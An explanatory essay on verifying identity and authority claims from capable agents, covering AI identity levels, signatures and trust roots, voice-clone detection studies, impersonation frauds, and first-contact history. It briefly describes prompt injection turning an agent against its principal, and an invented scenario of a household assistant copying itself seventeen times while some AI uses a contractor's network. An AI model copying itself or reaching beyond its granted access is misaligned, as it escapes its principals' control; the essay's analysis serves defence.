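# Verifying claims of identity and authority from vastly more capable agents

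## What does it mean to verify an identity, an origin or an authority?

Identity verification means checking a claim about who someone is. Border officers do it with passports, banks do it with cards and PINs, and web browsers do it each time they open a secure page. The claimant makes the claim, and the verifier decides whether to believe it. Everyday methods work because an impostor finds some sign hard to produce, such as a face or a password, but this gets easier as the claimant grows more capable. A claimant far more capable than the verifier may be able to imitate any sign the verifier thinks to ask for. The spread of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with little supervision, has made this a practical problem, because whoever receives a message from an agent has to work out what sent it and on whose orders.

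### One message, three claims

Suppose a bank receives a payment instruction over the internet. The sender gives the name of an AI model and the company that runs it, and says it has permission to move money out of a customer's account. The model's name is a claim of identity. The company's name is a claim of provenance, which means the origin and history of a model, message or file. The permission is a claim of mandate, which means that a principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts) has given the agent this authority within certain limits.

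Each claim can be true while the other two are false. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, a fraudster can run it on a rented machine. The bank is then dealing with the model named, but the company isn't involved and the customer has authorised nothing. In a second case, the instruction does come from the company's servers, but the company has put a cheaper model behind the old name and the customer's permission ran out last year. In a third, the customer did give permission to whichever assistant holds a certain access code, but a different model at a different company now holds that code and still uses the old names. A bank that cares only about authority might reasonably pay in the third case. An investigator looking for the maker of a faulty agent would care about identity and origin, and hardly at all about authority.

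Recent work on agents makes similar distinctions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation" among the things people need to establish. In finance, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) groups these questions under "know-your-agent", by analogy with the checks banks run on customers, and treats reliability as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Even if a bank confirms every name and permission in the message, the agent may still make bad decisions.

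### Four levels of AI identity

A claim of identity is ambiguous because "the AI" can refer to several things. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish four levels of identity and warn that people who confuse them choose unsuitable safeguards. The lowest level is based on a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds.

| Level | What it covers | How long it lasts | In the payment case |
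|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, architecture and training history | Until someone retrains it | The model that the sender names |
| Configured agent | Standing instructions, persona and tools added to the model | A session or a task | The payments assistant that the company built |
| Running process | One execution on one machine | Briefly | The program that sent this message |
| Delegated authority | What a principal has allowed | As long as the grant | The customer's permission |

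A check at one level does not verify the others. Developers publish model cards, documents that describe a model's training and intended use, but a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model answering is the one it describes. Otsuka and colleagues think most weaknesses arise at the level of the configured agent, since an attacker can plant instructions in the text an agent reads (a technique called prompt injection) or steal its access codes without altering the model. Cloud systems can certify that the bank is communicating with a trusted process, but not what that process will do next. Delegated authority, unlike the rest, is a grant that a model, an agent or a process may carry, and the standards for passing such grants along are still incomplete.

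Other authors divide the subject differently. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, has separate terms for the model, the running instance, the delegator and the provider (the organisation that builds or hosts the agent). *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithm, behaviour, cryptographic key and delegation. It counts an agent's measured performance over time as part of its identity, so that a verifier can notice when an operator swaps in another model. Otsuka and colleagues reject behaviour as an identity signal, because the same prompt can lead to different actions on successive runs. The two positions are partly compatible, since a single answer may vary while the average over many answers holds steady.

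### Why "the same agent" is ambiguous

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. The copies are the same model, even if their operators configure them differently. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that whoever makes a copy must also choose what to include: the weights alone, the weights with their standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far. If two copies then diverge, nothing in either shows which is the original. *The Artificial Self* adds that operators can pause an AI, run several instances of it at once, or return it to an earlier state, none of which happens to a bank's human customers.

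Philosophers have proposed answers, but it is not obvious that these would help a bank verify an identity. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation and its memory, rather than to the model or the hardware. On that view, a new thread with no shared memory is a new interlocutor, even if every name and key stays the same. *SoulAuth* (2026), an identity system design for people and long-lived AI agents, deliberately leaves the question open. Its records can show that events before and after a move to new software belong to one registered identity, but not that the "same mind" made the move.

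Arbel and colleagues approach the question through legal responsibility, using an invented case set in 2030. A household assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection, and months later federal agents arrive because some AI used a defence contractor's network. The logs contain an approval from an agent that identified itself as a particular build of Anthropic's model Claude, but nobody claims it. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an action to the human behind it, from "thick" identity, which picks out the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. They think law will need both, because agents make many decisions that no human reviews. Thick identity is much harder to establish, since observers must infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, and two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

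Thin identity is enough for most transactions, but copying causes trouble there too. Suppose a customer lets an assistant spend up to $1,000, and somebody starts a hundred copies of it that all hold the same credential (whatever a claimant presents as evidence of identity or mandate). The bank receives a hundred valid requests, and unless it keeps its own running total, it can't tell that anything is wrong.

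### What a claimant knows, holds or is, and who vouches for it

Security engineers sort the evidence for an identity claim into something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a key stored on a phone; and something you are, such as a fingerprint. NIST, the US government's standards institute, lists these as the three authentication factors in its *Glossary*.

Such evidence establishes less than it seems to. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) describes authentication as showing that a visitor controls certain secrets, which gives reasonable assurance that today's visitor is the one who came before. Authentication does not supply the visitor's name, which comes from an earlier step. In that step, set out in NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, an organisation examines documents such as a driving licence, opens an account, and ties a password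 or device to it. Everyone who later accepts the login relies on that organisation's word. Vouching is therefore a fourth ground for belief, and the other three depend on it whenever the verifier wants to know more than whether the same party has returned.

NIST wrote these guidelines for people, and they fit AI agents badly. An agent has no body to measure. It can hold a key or know a password, but whoever copies the agent may copy those too, and the copy works as well as the original. Temoshok and colleagues concede that their protections do not cover people who willingly share their secrets, and that few technical controls can detect such sharing. This is the exception among people, but an operator who runs a hundred copies of one agent does it routinely.

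### Hashes, signatures, challenges and trust roots

Four tools do most of the technical work, and each makes up for something that another lacks.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a computer calculates from data of any length. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find data that produces a hash chosen in advance, or two different pieces of data with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a model's weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can recalculate the hash and compare. This does not help the bank, which never sees the weights, only messages from a machine that someone else controls.

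A digital signature lets a bank check an instruction sent from a distance. The signer has two linked keys, a private one kept secret and a public one anybody may have. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. If the check succeeds, the bank knows that someone with the private key signed the instruction and that nobody has altered it since. The instruction might still be old, because signatures don't protect against replay, as NIST notes. A thief who records a signed order for $500 could send it again.

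Challenge and response prevents replay. The bank sends a random value it has never used before, and the claimant has to combine that value with its secret key and return the result. A recording of an earlier answer fails because it was computed from a different value. A correct answer shows that the key is in use now, by the claimant or by someone the claimant can reach.

The verifier must still establish whose key it is. A certificate is a signed document that links a name to a public key, and the authority that signs it has its own key, which another authority may certify. This chain must end at a trust root, a party or key that the verifier accepts without further proof. Engineers usually call this a "trust anchor", which NIST's *trust anchor* entry defines as an authority "for which trust is assumed". No calculation justifies that assumption. The bank's trust root came with its software,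 from a regulator or from an in-person meeting, and if that source was false, every later check will pass without establishing whose key it is.

Together these tools link a name to a key and a key to a message. They do not verify a mandate unless the customer also signs the permission.

### How much a sign is worth

A simple rule from probability gives the value of any sign, whether a tone of voice or a cryptographic signature:

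posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the verifier gives, before seeing the sign, that the claimant is genuine, and the posterior odds are the odds the verifier gives after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the chance that a genuine claimant would show the sign, divided by the chance that an impostor would.

Suppose a claimant is equally likely to be genuine or an impostor, so the odds are 1 to 1. If 95% of genuine claimants show the sign and 5% of impostors do, the ratio is 95/5, or 19. Seeing the sign then moves the odds to 19 to 1 and raises belief that the claimant is genuine from 50% to 95%. If half of impostors can produce the sign, belief rises only to about 66%. If impostors learn to show it as often as genuine claimants do, the ratio falls to 1 and belief stays at 50%. The sign is then no longer evidence, even though genuine claimants show it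 as often as before and it may look just as impressive.

The starting odds also matter. If only one claimant in a hundred is genuine, the original sign, with its likelihood ratio of 19, raises the probability that a claimant is genuine to about 16%, so the verifier should still expect an impostor.

Checking more signs helps less if the same impostors can fake them all. Two independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 19, would have a combined ratio of 361 and take a verifier from even odds to 99.7%. But an impostor who can imitate a voice can probably imitate a writing style too. If everyone who fakes one sign also fakes the other, the second adds nothing.

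The rule also explains why signatures are useful. A genuine key holder can always sign, while an impostor has to steal the key or break the signature scheme. If one impostor in a thousand manages that, the ratio is 1,000, and a single signature raises the probability that the claimant is genuine from 50% to 99.9%. A display of great ability shows that the claimant is capable, which may already be clear, but by the same rule it is weak evidence of identity when several parties could put on the same display.

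### Three meanings of "can mimic any signal"

Everything in the rule depends on what impostors can do, and the phrase "can mimic any signal" covers three quite different powers.

A claimant may be able to copy behaviour, including speech, style, knowledge and habits of reasoning. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) examines how users recognise an answer as typical of Claude, and distinguishes being Claude from seeming like Claude. A human parodist or another model can imitate Claude's manner, and Claude can answer in a very different one if a user asks. Manner is therefore unreliable evidence of whether an answer came from Claude. The ability to copy behaviour does not by itself let a claimant sign with a cryptographic key it does not hold.

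Breaking or stealing keys is a greater power. Theft requires no new mathematics, and a thief with a stolen long-term secret can pose as its owner until someone resets the secret. It is a separate and harder question whether signatures would remain secure against a claimant able to find new mathematics. Hijacking an agent achieves much the same result as theft with less effort because, as Otsuka and colleagues observe, an agent keeps its valid credentials when prompt injection turns it against its principal.

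A claimant's greatest power is control of the channel and the witnesses. NIST assumes by default that attackers may impersonate either party anywhere along a network. A claimant with full control could also answer the telephone when the bank rings to confirm, deceive the authority that issues certificates, or alter what appears on the bank clerk's screen. If it controls every source the verifier can consult, all the likelihood ratios fall to 1 and no protocol helps. Partial control is more realistic, and in that case a witness the claimant cannot reach is very useful. AI verifiers are more exposed than people because, as *The Artificial Self* points out, they typically cannot sense where they are running and others can easily place them in a simulated environment.

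A claim that some check works, or that none can, means little unless its author states which of these powers the claimant has. Ramil and colleagues specify an adversary that can see all network traffic, register valid identities and copy models using negligible resources, but cannot break standard cryptography. They criticize a rival scheme for relying on an outside issuer, because an adversary who took control of that issuer could have it certify a swapped model. Their own guarantees of who signed what would fail against a claimant that can forge signatures.

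## How well can people spot an AI impersonating someone they know?

Copying behaviour is the least of these three powers, and fraudsters can already buy some of it. Commercial services can clone a voice from a short recording and speak any text in it, and in 2024 some charged as little as $5 a month. Researchers have tested how well people spot clones by asking listeners whether they are hearing the same person and whether they are hearing a real human. The answers can differ because a clone may sound human but not like the person it copies.

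### Listening tests

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with the 2024 version of ElevenLabs' voice-cloning service. In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some voices might be artificial. The median listener judged 83% of the clones to be the person they copied, but said "same person" for only 11% of the pairs that matched two different people with similar voices. In another experiment, 300 people labeled single clips as real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and people did better at this second task when the clips were longer.

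In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of recordings came from the same person, using the voices of 100 American public figures and a newer cloning system, Cartesia's Sonic 3. Listeners judged a clone and its source to be different people in 41% of responses, but they also did so in 31% of responses when both recordings were genuine and came from the same speaker on separate occasions. A person's voice varies considerably between recordings, so a listener who rejects every voice that sounds slightly wrong will also reject many real friends.

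Results on the second question vary more. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan and colleagues, 2025) tested people on 80 voices, half of them artificial. Euronews (2025) reported that listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be real. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 Spanish speakers on clones from ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2 model. The listeners did little better than chance on Japanese audiobooks but judged 74.5% of the Spanish celebrity interviews correctly, perhaps because the clones reproduced the hesitations of spontaneous speech less well.

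| Test | Question | Genuine voices accepted | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Same person? | 100% (median) | 83% (median) |
| Tang and Groh | Same person? | 69% | 59% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Real human? | 67% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Real human? | 62% | 58% |
| López-Jareño and colleagues, Spanish interviews | Real human? | 78% | 29% |

The gap between the last two columns matters more than either figure alone. By the likelihood-ratio rule, Tang and Groh's figures imply that a listener who starts at even odds and hears the right voice should be only about 54% sure that the speaker is the real person.

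Scam calls may be harder still. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 participants on recordings of human speakers and generic Play.ht voices reading the same fraud scripts. Participants labelled only 37.5% of the clips correctly, often with moderate or high confidence, and tended to rely on pauses and filler words that the artificial voices also produced. With so few listeners and only four voices, this is weak evidence that people do worse than chance. In a preregistered test, with the analysis fixed in advance, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that people beat chance at detecting both AI-generated faces and AI-generated voices (*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*).

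The broadest summary is *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 56 papers. People recognised about 56% of fakes overall and 62% of fake audio, but the margins of error were too wide to show clearly that either figure was better than guessing. Those papers tested systems from 2024 or earlier. Results vary most for video. *Is this real?* (2026) lists studies of fake video in which average accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%. Much of that spread probably comes from the quality of the fakes, so the high scores are a poor guide to what a well-equipped impostor could do.

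### Does knowing the person help?

Most of these listeners were judging strangers. Lavan and colleagues think people might do better with a husband or a close colleague, because they form detailed and robust impressions of voices they know well. There is little direct evidence for this. López-Jareño and colleagues asked listeners whether they knew each Spanish celebrity's voice, and accuracy was 76.7% for known voices and 73.9% for unknown ones, which was not a significant difference. However, people know a celebrity's voice much less well than a sister's, so the result may not apply to close relatives.

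*"You Creep! It Really Worked!"* (2025) comes closest to the real situation. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned one person's voice, and used it to phone the other with a request, making the call appear to come from that person's own number. The combination was highly persuasive. Fourteen people are too few to give a success rate, and the design can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the number. But the study does show that knowing someone well doesn't reliably protect against an impersonation of them.

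Conversation could make an impersonator easier to spot than a recorded clip does, because a suspicious listener can ask questions. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 participants took turns exchanging text messages with a person and a program at the same time, for five minutes, and then chose which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instruction, 56% of the time. They chose GPT-4o, without that instruction, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. All of these models are now well behind the best available.

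Passing as a human is easier than passing as a particular person. Jones and Bergen's participants had never met the person they were trying to pick out, so they couldn't ask about a shared holiday or last week's meeting, as a friend could. Such questions help less the more the impostor has found out, and fraudsters preparing a large theft tend to find out a lot.

### Rubio, Fideuram and Arup

In mid-June 2025, somebody opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov and began contacting officials as the US Secretary of State. The impostor approached at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and left voicemails for at least two, according to a State Department cable obtained by CBS News (*"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*). The name looked official, but Signal users choose their own display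 names and nobody checks them. The department discovered the attempt and warned all embassies and consulates on July 3 (Fortune, 2025). An official told the Associated Press that the approaches had failed. The department has not said publicly how it discovered the attempt, or whether any of the five called Rubio's office before deciding what to do.

In February 2026, impostors deceived Paolo Molesini, the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank owned by Intesa Sanpaolo. He received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a deal abroad. A man who sounded like a prominent lawyer then phoned him. Molesini knew the lawyer and recognised the voice, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). Sources quoted in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources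 say* (2026) say the callers had cloned the voice with AI. Fideuram sent about €95 million abroad and later recovered more than half, but about €36 million is still missing.

Molesini and the bank's head of finance each had a chance to stop the fraud. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), citing a Milan court's seizure order, reports that Molesini saw that the message came from an unfamiliar number but found the tone and the references convincing. The head of finance also had to act before any money moved. Posing as the chief executive, the impostors had written to tell him that Molesini would be in touch about confidential transfers. When Molesini contacted him, each man seemed to confirm the other's story. None of these accounts describes anyone calling the real Messina on a number the bank already had.

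The accounts differ on how the fraud came to light. Reuters and il Giornale credit Fideuram's own controls, while Williams writes that a Portuguese bank reported the transfers as suspicious two days after the first message. In both versions, the people who raised the alarm were looking at the payments, so the quality of the cloned voice made no difference to them.

Cloned voices have been fooling company staff since at least 2019. *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) recounts how the head of a British firm transferred €220,000 that year on the instructions of a voice that sounded like his manager's. The best-known case involved video. In January 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, and suspected a scam.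 The employee was reassured by a video call with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fakes, according to Hong Kong police. The employee then made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million (US$25 million) and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. Unlike Molesini, this employee had tried to check, but did so through a call that the impostors had set up.

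### Obeying an unknown doctor

An impersonator can sometimes succeed without a good imitation. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, in which a researcher telephoned 22 nurses on duty in American hospital wards. He introduced himself as a doctor they had never met and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, hospital rules forbade orders by telephone, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. An observer had to stop 21 of the 22 nurses from giving the capsules, which were harmless. When Hofling's team described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would refuse.

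The nurses had no voice to compare the caller's with, so he did not need to sound like anyone else. A title and a confident manner were enough, and better detection of cloned voices would not have helped.

Eleven years later, *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (Rank and Jacobson, 1977) reported a very different result, with only 2 of 18 nurses ready to give the overdose. This time the drug was Valium, which nurses knew well, the caller used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Several things had changed at once, and a decade had passed, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. The familiar name should, if anything, have made obedience more likely. The more plausible explanations are that these nurses could see for themselves that the order was dangerous and that they had colleagues to ask, both of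 which let them judge the request without first settling who made it.

### Checks that do not depend on recognition

A second channel is a separate way to confirm a claim. The most common is the call-back, in which the person who receives a request ends the conversation and calls back on a number they already had. Cloning someone's voice doesn't let an impostor answer that person's phone. The real person can also say whether they made the request, so one call checks both identity and authority.

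The person checking must place the call, using a number from an independent source. An incoming call that displays the right number is weak evidence, as the seven pairs of friends and relatives discovered, and a reply to the original message goes back to the impostor. The person must also check before acting on the request. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who heard an acquaintance's voice asking for money for a relative in hospital, and paid 95,990 rupees within an hour. He contacted the acquaintance only after the transfer, and learned that the acquaintance had never called.

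A call-back works only if the stored number is right and the impostor does not control the person's phone or line. An impostor who has stolen the phone, or persuaded the phone company to move the number to another one, can answer in the cloned voice. A verifier worried about this can visit the person or ask a colleague who works in the same office as them.

Two people can agree on a code word in advance, and whoever later claims to be one of them has to say it. This doesn't depend on using a particular telephone line. The participants in *"You Creep! It Really Worked!"* saw no other immediate defence against fake family emergencies, and stressed that the word must be hard for a scammer to infer. The method works only if the impostor has never heard the word and can't coax it out of someone. It also becomes less secure with use, because an eavesdropper can replay the word. Even the correct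 word doesn't show that the person saying it has a right to any money they ask for.

Second approvers protect an organisation against one person's mistake. If two people must approve a payment, an impostor has to deceive both, and someone who hasn't heard the voice or felt the urgency may question the request. This assumes that the impostor can't reach the second approver, and that the second approver does more than trust the first. Both assumptions failed at Fideuram, where human fraudsters reached two executives. An AI able to hold many conversations at once could contact everyone in a company who can approve a payment.

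Better mimicry alone doesn't defeat any of these checks. They usually fail because people skip them. The impostors at Fideuram demanded speed and secrecy, and the message to Arup's employee also described a secret transaction, which made calling the boss feel like disobedience. A rule that employees must call back about every large transfer removes some of that pressure, because they don't have to decide whether the boss sounds odd.

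## What did peoples at first contact make of strangers with unfamiliar powers?

Code words and call-backs depend on an earlier meeting. On his third Pacific voyage, the British navigator James Cook arranged passwords for his two ships to exchange if they lost each other and met again, as the philosopher Ian Hacking describes in *Aloha, aloha*. The crew that hailed first would ask the ship's name, the other would answer "King George", and the exchange would continue with "Queen Charlotte" and "God Preserve". Cook and the people of Hawaii had no such arrangement when they met, so the Hawaiians had to work out what he was from what they could see and what they already believed.

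In the traditional account of first contact, the hosts took the Europeans for gods and submitted to them. Nicholas Griffiths writes in the *Introduction* (2024) to his book *Fallen From Heaven* that Western historians accepted this account uncritically in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and began to question it in the 1950s and 1960s. The two most famous cases are Cook in Hawaii and Hernán Cortés in Mexico. Hamlin notes in *Imagined Apotheoses* that both stories, as usually told, have a strong leader whom the natives mistake for a returning god. He suspects that Europeans brought this plot with them. The evidence is much better for Cook than for Cortés.

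### Cook at Kealakekua Bay

Cook's ships first called at the Hawaiian island of Kaua'i in January 1778. They returned that November, sailed most of the way round the largest island, Hawai'i, and anchored in Kealakekua Bay on 17 January 1779. They anchored during the Makahiki, a new year festival of about four months in honour of Lono, a god of peace and fertility. For 23 days of the festival, attendants carried Lono's image clockwise round the island. The image was a tall pole with a sheet of white bark cloth hanging from a cross-piece.

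*Captain Cook at Hawaii* (Sahlins, 1989) reconstructs Cook's reception from his officers' journals. A warrior and priest named Koah came aboard, wrapped Cook in red cloth, gave him a small pig and made a long speech. He then took Cook ashore to the temple of Hikiau. Men with wands walked ahead crying "O Lono", and people threw themselves to the ground or fled. In the temple, Koah and James King, one of Cook's lieutenants, each held out one of Cook's arms while priests brought a baked hog, breadfruit and coconuts. The priests chanted, the crowd answered "Erono", and one priest rubbed Cook's face and arms with chewed coconut.

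The priests repeated the ceremony on later days. The ships left early in February, but a damaged mast soon forced them back, and some Hawaiians now mocked Cook. In the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account in The New York Review of Books (1995), Cook came ashore in a temper on 14 February, firing his pistol, and a crowd stabbed and clubbed him to death. Two priests later smuggled a piece of the body out to the ship. They wept and asked when "Erono" would return and what he would do to them.

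### God, chief or European myth?

Marshall Sahlins argues that Hawaiians received Cook as Lono, and his best evidence is the ceremony at Hikiau. Hawaiian writers describe a rite called the *hānaipū*, in which a chief fed Lono's image by feeding the man who carried it. One of these writers, Kelou Kamakau, had seen the festival as an adult, before Hawaiians gave up their old religion in 1819. The rite involved calls and responses, pork, coconut pudding, the drink kava and an ointment of chewed coconut. King's journal describes nearly all of these at Hikiau, with Cook in the place of the image and his arms stretched out like its cross-piece.

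The calendar fits less exactly. Hawaiians used a lunar calendar, and an eclipse that the ships' officers logged on 4 January 1779 confirms the moon's phases but not which lunar month it was. On the dating Sahlins prefers, Lono's image went round the island between 14 December and 4 January, while Cook was sailing round it in the same direction. Under this dating, the season ended on 2 February, just before he left. On the other possible dating, it ended on 3 January, two weeks before he anchored. Sahlins also allows that the Hawaiians may have adjusted the festival to suit Cook's movements, which is plausible but makes the theory harder to refute.

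He explains the killing the same way. Lono was supposed to depart at the end of the season, and Cook did. When the broken mast brought him back, he was a god arriving at the wrong time, which threatened the king and the order of the year. This part of the theory is weaker, because the journals record the temple ceremony in detail but nobody wrote down what the crowd on the beach was thinking.

The Sri Lankan anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere rejected all this in a 1992 book, which he defended against reviewers in *How to Write a Cook Book* (Obeyesekere, 1994). He argues that Europeans invented the story that Hawaiians took Cook for a god, the latest in a line of stories about explorers that goes back to Columbus and Cortés. On his account, Hawaiians reasoned about Cook much as anyone would and could see that he was a man. They named him "Lono" and installed him as a high chief because their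 king, Kalani'opu'u, wanted his help in a war against Maui.

Obeyesekere makes two strong points about the evidence. Much of the Hawaiian testimony comes from histories compiled after American missionaries arrived in 1820, some by early converts. He thinks nobody can treat these texts as a plain record of 1779, though he doesn't dismiss them. He also points out that King and the surgeon David Samwell describe a priest, Omiah, whom people also called Lono and revered almost as a god. When Cook and Omiah attended a boxing match together and the crowd shouted "O Lono", an officer assumed they meant Cook, but Obeyesekere thinks they meant the priest.

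Valeri (1994), a colleague of Sahlins at the University of Chicago, used what scholars know of Hawaiian ritual to test the theory that Cook became a chief. He found no sign in any officer's journal that the king asked for help against Maui, though the officers noted such requests elsewhere. But the first part of the ceremony at Hikiau, in front of the image of the war god Kū, resembles a sacrifice that ruling chiefs made, which supports Obeyesekere, while the second part resembles only the *hānaipū*, which supports Sahlins. Valeri concluded that the priests had created a new ceremony for a visitor who fitted none of the old ones. He suspected that they feared Cook might be a conqueror and were trying to fix him in the role of the peaceful god.

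The missionaries are also unlikely to have invented the story that Hawaiians saw Cook as a god. Sahlins argued this in 1989, before Obeyesekere's book, against a group of Danish scholars who held a view similar to Obeyesekere's. The missionaries were Americans at odds with the British residents, so a legend that tied Hawaii to a British god would have hurt their side. The question about Lono's return is far older than the missions. King reported it in 1779. William Bligh, another of Cook's officers, dismissed the report, but two other members of the expedition confirmed it. In 1791 Hawaiians asked the trader James Colnett whether Cook would come back.

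The dispute depends largely on what "god" means. Obeyesekere takes Cook's hunger and mortality as evidence that Hawaiians can't have thought him divine. Valeri replies that Hawaiian gods were always hungry, could die if nobody fed them, and put up with much mockery, especially during the Makahiki. A person named Lono shared in the god's nature to some degree, so Cook could be both a chief and a god. Griffiths, in *The Tradition of the Apotheosis in Hawaiʻi* (2024), similarly finds Sahlins's reading closer to the Hawaiian evidence, provided readers don't confuse an *akua*, or ancestor god, with the Christian God. Geertz also found Sahlins more persuasive, and Hacking, who at first sided with Obeyesekere, came to think Sahlins was more likely to be right.

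Even if Sahlins is right, the Hawaiians had not verified an identity. Cook never claimed to be Lono and probably didn't know that he was showing the signs of Lono's arrival. Those signs were the season, the direction of his voyage and the size of his ships, and another captain could have shown them too. In December 1788, nearly ten years after Cook's death, Hawaiians at Kealakekua gave Captain William Douglas of the *Iphigenia* a very similar ritual welcome. Sahlins cites this to prove that the Makahiki existed. The welcome also suggests that the signs had a likelihood ratio close to 1, at least for distinguishing between visiting captains.

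### Cortés and the return of Quetzalcoatl

Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, examined when each part of the familiar story about Cortés and the Aztecs first appeared in writing. In that story, the Aztecs believed that their god Quetzalcoatl had gone east and would return in a certain year. Cortés happened to land in that year, 1519, and the ruler Moctezuma took him for the god. Cortés's own letters are the only surviving documents that an eyewitness certainly wrote at the time, and he never wrote that anyone took him for a god. His former chaplain, Francisco López de Gómara, who had never been to the New World, was one of the first to say so in print, in a history published in 1552.

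The part of the story about Quetzalcoatl developed gradually. Townsend, drawing on a study by Susan Gillespie, finds no evidence that a myth about his departure or return existed before the conquest. Texts from the first decades after the conquest describe an exiled hero who was mortal and had other names. Writers began to call him Quetzalcoatl only in the 1540s, and the first to do so were not writing in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. A Franciscan friar known as Motolinía, who reached Mexico in 1524, connected the hero's return with the white sails of Cortés's ships. He then seems to have remembered that all the Spaniards were supposed to be gods, and added that when the Spaniards came ashore, the people decided they were seeing many gods instead of one.

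The full story first appears in the Florentine Codex, an account of Aztec life and history that the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Indigenous students and edited in the 1560s, more than forty years after the landing. It does not hold together well:

- Quetzalcoatl was not a leading god in Moctezuma's capital. He was prominent in Cholula, which was the one city to mount a concerted attack on Cortés as he marched inland.
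- In the Codex itself, people also take an earlier explorer, Juan de Grijalva, for Quetzalcoatl. He landed in 1518, so Cortés's arrival in the right year can't explain the mistake.
- The peaceful Quetzalcoatl who hated human sacrifice looks like a European addition. Spanish priests had a theory that a Christian saint had once visited the Americas.

Townsend thinks the students had their own reason to accept the story. They were sons and grandsons of the priests and nobles whose job had been to foresee such events. If their forebears had read the omens and believed a god was coming, that would explain why they failed to stop him. The old men whom the students interviewed had probably fought the Spaniards in their youth, but they had not sat in Moctezuma's council. The Codex reads like a fable when it describes his fears and like a military record when it describes the later battles.

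One part of the tradition does seem to go back to 1519. The Aztecs and their neighbours often called the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". The word could also mean a capricious and powerful being, or a person who played the part of a god in a ceremony. The soldier Bernal Díaz tells how Cortés, having learned this, sent some allies an old musketeer called Heredia, who was lame, scarred and blind in one eye, to fire his gun in the woods and frighten their enemies. The joke makes sense only if a *teotl* could be an ugly sorcerer. Moctezuma is also said to have sent magicians against the strangers, and magicians fought human enemies. Townsend adds that the hosts' society named everyone by their city or their office, and the Spaniards had neither, so their hosts had to find something else to call them.

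*Meeting the Gods* examines four episodes in which Mexicans supposedly called the newcomers gods, and all four accounts come to us through European editors. In *The Tradition of the Apotheosis in Mesoamerica* (2024), Griffiths agrees with Townsend that people put the Quetzalcoatl story together after the conquest to make sense of what had happened, and he finds no evidence that Moctezuma treated Cortés as a god when they met. In *The Tradition of the Apotheosis in the Andes* (2024), he similarly reports that nobody writing at the time of first contact in Peru called the Spaniards gods or linked them with the god Viracocha. Andeans who later called the Spaniards Viracochas were fitting them into the Andean past.

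Cook's officers wrote down the ceremony at Hikiau soon after it happened, so scholars can argue about what it meant. For the conquest of Mexico, scholars mostly have the next generation's explanation of the defeat.

### What "from the sky" meant

The historian Matthew Restall traces the tradition that Indigenous Americans took Spaniards for gods back to Christopher Columbus, who wrote in 1492 that Caribbean islanders believed he had come from *cielo*. Griffiths, in *The Tradition of the Apotheosis in Early Spanish America* (2024), follows Restall in noting that Columbus never used the Spanish word for gods. *Cielo* means both "heaven" and "sky", and translators who chose "heaven" turned a remark about where he came from into a religious belief.

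Columbus probably did not understand even the remark. He had no reliable interpreter. He wrote that he and one chief had not understood each other, then reported that the chief had offered him the whole island. His journal is lost, and the surviving text is a copy by the friar Bartolomé de Las Casas, who paraphrased about four-fifths of it and believed that God had sent Columbus to spread Christianity.

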